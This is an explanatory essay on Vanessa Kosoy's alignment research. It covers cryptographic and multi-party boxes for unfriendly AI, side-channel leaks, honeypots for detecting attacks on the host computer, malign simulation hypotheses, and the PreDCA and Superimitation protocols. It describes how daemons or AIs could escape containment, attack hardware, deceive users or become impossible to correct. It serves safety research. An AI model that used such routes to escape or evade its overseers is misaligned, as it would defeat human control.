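A 2026 forum post, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposes replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute together and none of them can read the data. For example, three machines could share the bit 1 by each holding one bit, with an odd sum, such as 0, 1 and 0 or 1, 1 and 1. Each machine's bit is random and by itself reveals nothing about the shared bit. To add two hidden bits, each machine adds its own shares of them, but to multiply them the machines have to exchange messages.

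The proposal's author says this is orders of magnitude faster than homomorphic encryption and doesn't depend on any unproven mathematical assumption. *FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that multi-party computation would make the box at least 100 times slower, but that estimate is for adding it to homomorphic encryption rather than using it alone.

The secrecy depends on most of the machines not leaking their shares, rather than on a hard mathematical problem. That is a reasonable condition when rival organisations own the machines and the danger is that they might conspire. It is harder to meet when the danger is a physical side effect, because signals from every machine may reach the same surroundings. A receiver that detected all three shares could add them and recover the hidden bit. The machines would need to be well shielded from one another or far apart, and distance would slow the messages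 they exchange for each multiplication.

Because encryption requires so much extra computation, Kosoy also suggested a way to leave the AI unencrypted. Engineers would build a mathematical model of the software, the hardware and their immediate surroundings. They would then prove that nothing inside could break the system, and that very little information could leave except through the permitted outputs. Kosoy doubted that the leak could be zero, so someone would also have to show that an aligned AI would probably defeat a daemon limited to this small leak. She didn't know what physical assumptions such a proof would need. A mature AI might design its own defences against daemons, but it would have to do so before the daemons grew out of control.

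## Treating attacks on the machine as side effects of running programs

Kosoy's 2018 agenda relied on regret bounds against one kind of attack and mainly on encryption against the other. Her later work tries to cover both with one theory. She counts an AI's decision to run a program as an action. Any damage the program does to the computer is then a consequence of that action, which the AI can consider in advance like any other risk.

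### The core and the envelope

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes what Kosoy calls a metacognitive agent. Besides the usual actions and observations, it has an internal interface through which it can run any program and see the result. The part of the agent that learns and decides is called the core, and the external computer that runs the programs it chooses is called the envelope. In a chess player built this way, the core might only decide which positions to analyse, and the envelope would analyse them. The core learns about computations much as it learns about the world, by trying things and updating its beliefs.

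Suppose a program on the envelope reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in the core's code. AIXI cannot represent this danger, because thinking isn't one of its actions. A metacognitive agent can estimate the probability that a program will corrupt its code and treat the corrupted state as a trap. In the earlier notation, the choice of program becomes part of the output y, and the damage becomes part of g, the effect of y on the world.

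This approach works only if the core can't attack the machine without using the envelope, which Kosoy states as an assumption. The hardware evidence gives it some support, since a single pass through a neural network has little control over memory. The assumption is harder to rely on for a language model that writes code, because much of the reasoning happens inside the network, where a daemon could choose a harmful program on purpose.

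### How much caution is enough

As with any trap, an agent can't safely learn from experience which programs wreck its computer, so its caution has to come from its prior. Kosoy wants a prior under which the vast majority of programs, but not all, are harmless. An agent certain that programs had no side effects might simulate a malign agent that then escaped from the simulation, which is one of her examples of a non-Cartesian daemon. If the agent instead expected every program to cause harm, it wouldn't run any and so would learn nothing.

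Suppose, for example, that running a program gains the agent 1 point and that losing the computer loses it 1 million. Running a program is then worthwhile only if the agent estimates the chance of losing the computer as a result at less than one in a million.

If the true chance of losing the computer is 1 in 100,000 for each program run, an agent with an accurate estimate runs nothing. An agent that believes the chance is one in a billion keeps running programs, and by the 100,000th it has a 63% chance of having lost the computer. If engineers harden the machine until the true chance is one in a billion, any estimate between one in a billion and one in a million lets the agent work without being overconfident. Kosoy expects that, in general, the more effort people put into securing the system, the easier it will be to find a suitable prior.

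Experience can't correct too much caution either, because an overly cautious agent never runs the programs it wrongly considers dangerous, so it never learns that they are safe. The designers therefore have to get the prior roughly right at the start. Kosoy says she hopes such a prior can be found, but she hasn't constructed one.

In a later note, Kosoy ignores side effects during the training phase, because accounting for them usually conflicts with the unlimited experiments that learning needs. The agent in this note has a Learner, which experiments on a Simulator and then writes a program for a Controller. The Controller deals with the outside world. Kosoy accepts that ignoring the Simulator's side effects might produce non-Cartesian daemons, but she thinks a process inside the training phase is unlikely to learn how to attack the computer, because it receives no observations from outside.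 That reason would not apply to a language model, which can learn about operating systems and their flaws from its training text.

### Choosing programs at random

A prior about typical programs gives little protection if a daemon chooses which program to run. Kosoy therefore also suggests quantilizing the agent's choice of programs, which again limits the growth in expected harm to a factor of 1/q. If one program in a billion in the trusted distribution is harmful and q is 1/1,000, the chance of harm from each draw is at most one in a million.

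However, an agent that thinks by running programs would draw a great many of them, and after a million draws the chance of harm could reach 63%. Designers would also need a trusted source of programs. Programs written at random would mostly be harmless, but few would be useful.

A footnote in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests slightly randomizing the code each time the agent runs a program. Many hardware attacks depend on fine details. Phoenix, for example, had to stay synchronized with the memory's refreshes. If the machine picked at random among many versions of a program that all calculate the same result, such an attack might work in only a few of them. Randomizing would help much less against an operating system flaw that a single request can trigger, because every version might still make that request. Kosoy says only that guarantees of this kind should be possible.

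### When the intended solution is easier than an attack

Kosoy also uses quantilization in a protocol for an AI that designs a tool, such as a very small machine, for people to use. The designers' reward function for the task covers only part of what they want. It might leave out the requirement that the AI not kill anyone while it works. Kosoy's "relative difficulty assumption" is that doing the task as intended is easier than any attack. If so, some level of optimization is strong enough for the task but too weak for an attack. The AI looks for this level by gradually reducing the fraction q until its plans meet a performance target.

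In an invented example, the AI has 10 million equally likely plans. Of these, 10,000 do the task as intended, and 10 succeed by attacking the computer. The attacks score slightly higher than the intended solutions, and all the other plans fail. The AI narrows its choice until about half its draws would succeed, which means drawing from the best 20,000 plans.

| Situation | Intended solutions | Attacks | Chance that a draw from the best 20,000 is an attack |
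|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption true | 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Assumption true, after hardening | 10,000 | 1 | 0.005% |
| Assumption false | 10 | 10,000 | 50% |

Kosoy thinks engineers can't feasibly harden a computer by hand against a superintelligent attacker. With this approach, they only have to make attacks harder than the task, which ordinary security work might achieve.

The AI must also stop narrowing its set of plans soon enough. In the first row, if it kept narrowing to the best 10 plans, every draw would be an attack. A malign hypothesis could try to cause this by making the AI believe it hadn't met the target yet. Kosoy proposes limiting the expected harm from narrowing too far, averaged over all the hypotheses the AI still considers possible.

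She protects against a false assumption with a honeypot, an extra goal that earns full reward and does no harm. It has to be harder to reach than the intended solution but easier than a real attack, and the users must be able to detect when the AI reaches it. For an AI that should have no internet access, the goal could be to send a harmless message to a particular address. Once the AI has sent the message, the users know that their security has failed, and the AI acts at random because it has nothing more to gain.

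Suppose only 1 of the 10 million plans works as intended and 10 are attacks. To succeed half the time, the AI would have to draw from the best 22 plans, with a 45% chance of an attack. If another 100 plans reach the honeypot, it can draw from the best 222 instead. The chance of an attack then falls to 4.5%, and the chance of setting off the alarm is 45%. This assumes that no malign hypothesis controls the ranking, since one that did could put the honeypot plans last.

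The relative difficulty assumption fails most obviously when the task is impossible, as it was for many of OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

If the AI learns its reward from examples, it may also learn to seek whatever people would label a success, which gives it a reason to deceive them. Kosoy suggests keeping models of people out of the AI's planning by using a separate set of data about people to check that the AI's concepts contain no such models. But this check encourages models of people to form in the intermediate calculations, which is safe only if those calculations are secure against non-Cartesian daemons, a condition Kosoy calls "a big 'if'".

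### Hypotheses that describe the universe

The tools so far limit what a hostile hypothesis can do. Kosoy's more ambitious plan is to identify such hypotheses and remove them, which requires a different kind of hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops the formal theory of that name, in which a hypothesis describes the universe and which programs run in it, whereas AIXI's hypotheses predict the inputs AIXI receives.

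An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected score. If action A earns an expected 10 points under one distribution and 2 under another, while action B earns 5 under both, the agent chooses B. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that a Bayesian agent has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior. Averaging the set of distributions into one would bring that limitation back.

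"Physicalism" refers to the content of the hypotheses. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents the theory as a mathematical version of the view that a thing exists if a particular computation runs somewhere in the universe. Under the theory, a computation runs if the physical facts leave only one possible answer to it. If someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, 63 is the only answer consistent with events, so the computation runs. If nothing depends on the answer, other answers are equally consistent with events, so the computation doesn't run. An operation called the bridge transform applies this test to a whole hypothesis.

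This removes an odd feature of agents like AIXI, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out give far too much weight to the idea that a constant of physics will double if every pixel in their camera turns the same colour. The idea is simple to describe in terms of the agent's inputs but extremely complicated to describe in terms of the laws of physics. The same feature may be why the malign hypothesis M has its lead. A physicalist agent also treats the computer it runs on as another part of the universe.

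### Discarding hostile hypotheses

Agents are programs, so a hypothesis that says which programs run also says which agents exist. Kosoy's protocol uses this information. She first called it PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, and it has four steps:

1. For each hypothesis, the AI finds its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing.
2. If any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards the hypothesis.
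3. In the remaining hypotheses, it identifies the human precursors and works out what they want.
4. It acts on a combination of those people's goals.

An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. The engineers who built the AI are precursors because they could have built something else. In M, the civilisation that simulates the AI's world is also a precursor, because it could have chosen not to run the simulation. Once the AI classifies that civilisation as malign, it discards M despite M's lead of 1,024 to 1.

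*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* also mentions a more direct remedy, an "atheist prior" that would rule out simulation hypotheses from the start. Kosoy thinks it might be very difficult to build in practice.

Kosoy says PreDCA deals with non-Cartesian daemons the same way as Cartesian ones. A malign hypothesis has to influence what the AI does to cause harm through the outputs, and has to influence which programs the AI runs on the envelope to attack the machine. A hypothesis the AI has already discarded can do neither.

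The claim depends on the earlier assumption that an attack on the machine needs the envelope, and on a second assumption that every daemon sits inside a hypothesis. Kosoy suspects that the second assumption is true if the AI learns only when it forms hypotheses and just calculates when it plans. In many modern systems, planning also involves learning, and for those she would count the learned estimates of future reward as part of the hypothesis.

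To find out whether a hypothesis contains a hostile civilisation, the AI may have to compute some of the hypothesis's predictions, perhaps on the envelope. The machine is safe only if the AI can recognise the civilisation before running it in enough detail for it to attack. Kosoy presents the protocol as a specification of what the AI should aim for and leaves the algorithm to later work, so she has not yet shown that this is possible.

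### From PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but more effectively. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies the agents and looks for a single user. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. Otherwise it infers the user's goals. It then chooses the policy that does best on average across the remaining hypotheses.

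The AI recognises the user by cause and effect. Kosoy imagines it starting up in a room where the user can see everything it outputs and it can see much of what the user does. No other agent should have such a close two-way connection with it. The AI imitates the user only as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

This version has no explicit step for discarding malign precursors. It relies on a conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Cartesian agents can reach different beliefs even under these conditions. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, she has more reason than he does to suspect that someone is simulating her point of view. But if Alice can see Bob, a simulation that fools her has to include him, so a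 physicalist Bob would expect to be in it too and would give it about the same probability as Alice does.

If the conjecture holds, a malign hypothesis can win only if the user would also believe it given the same evidence. The same reasoning would apply to the dangers of running programs, because an AI that was certain that running programs had no side effects would disagree with a user who knew that it did. But a user who underestimated those dangers could pass the mistake on to the AI.

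### The objection about updating

One reader asked Kosoy whether a daemon could sit in the procedure that updates the hypotheses rather than in a hypothesis. A real AI can't check every possible hypothesis, so it needs shortcuts for finding good ones. A daemon in those shortcuts could favour hypotheses that model the user slightly wrongly, to its own advantage. The filter would not catch this, because it examines each hypothesis and none of them would be hostile.

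Kosoy replied that the AI would avoid such shortcuts and use an algorithm proved, or at least conjectured, to converge to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Such proofs exist for simpler learning algorithms. For attacks on the computer, she pointed to the prior over side effects. She also hoped that a theorem based on the agreement conjecture would rule out every undesirable hypothesis, though nobody has yet worked out the theorem's exact assumptions.

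The reader accepted this reply, which does answer the objection for an AI that has such a proof. Nobody has one for a large neural network trained by gradient descent, so the objection still applies to the systems that companies build now. Convergence also concerns only which hypothesis the AI ends up with, not what runs on the machine along the way, so protection against attacks during learning still depends on the prior over side effects.

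### Weaknesses that Kosoy names

Kosoy's first concern about PreDCA was that the definition of a precursor might have serious gaps. If a hypothesis specifies that H creates the AI, then supposing that H did otherwise contradicts the hypothesis, and the test has no clear result. She proposed also testing slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave H's choice open.

She also had no concrete plan for the classifier. It might use an agent's intelligence, its computing power and a rough model of the human brain, but she thought it would need knowledge from outside computer science.

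The AI would also be hard to correct. Once it was confident it had identified the right people and their goals, it would defer to its users only as far as those goals required. If it had identified the wrong goals, its users might be unable to stop it. Kosoy thinks good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce this danger.

Physicalist Superimitation adds the concern that simulators might fool the AI with a crude copy of the user that the user wouldn't recognise as themselves. Kosoy suggests that the AI may have to accept such copies as the user. The room must also contain no other agent that the AI could mistake for the user. The priors that guard against traps and side effects might also make the AI less capable, and she doesn't know by how much.

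Kosoy is also unsure whether people reason as physicalist agents. If they don't, the AI could treat the user's point of view, rather than its own, as special. It might then believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would reject. She doesn't count this as misalignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing, but a malign hypothesis could still mislead both the AI and the user.

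### Changes from 2024 to 2026

The biggest change is the removal of a restriction called the monotonicity principle. In the original theory, an agent could never count the running of a program as bad. If a user thought it would be terrible to simulate a person in pain, the AI would have ignored that preference. Kosoy considered the restriction by far the biggest problem with the theory, and therefore with Physicalist Superimitation. She proposed a version without it, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* sets out in full.

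The principle also implies that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't become confident that a program is not running. This seems awkward for a defence against daemons, because the AI could never conclude from evidence alone that no hostile program was running.

Kosoy has also renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism "Formal Computational Realism" and the protocol "Computational Superimitation". In 2024, Kosoy still thought that aligning a full superintelligence with this protocol or a similar one would be easier than aligning an AI with deliberately restricted abilities.

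Around the end of 2024, Kosoy reviewed her 2023 overview and called metacognitive agents increasingly important, but said an in-depth analysis of them was still pending. Research connected with her programme continued into 2026, including a paper on predicting sequences.
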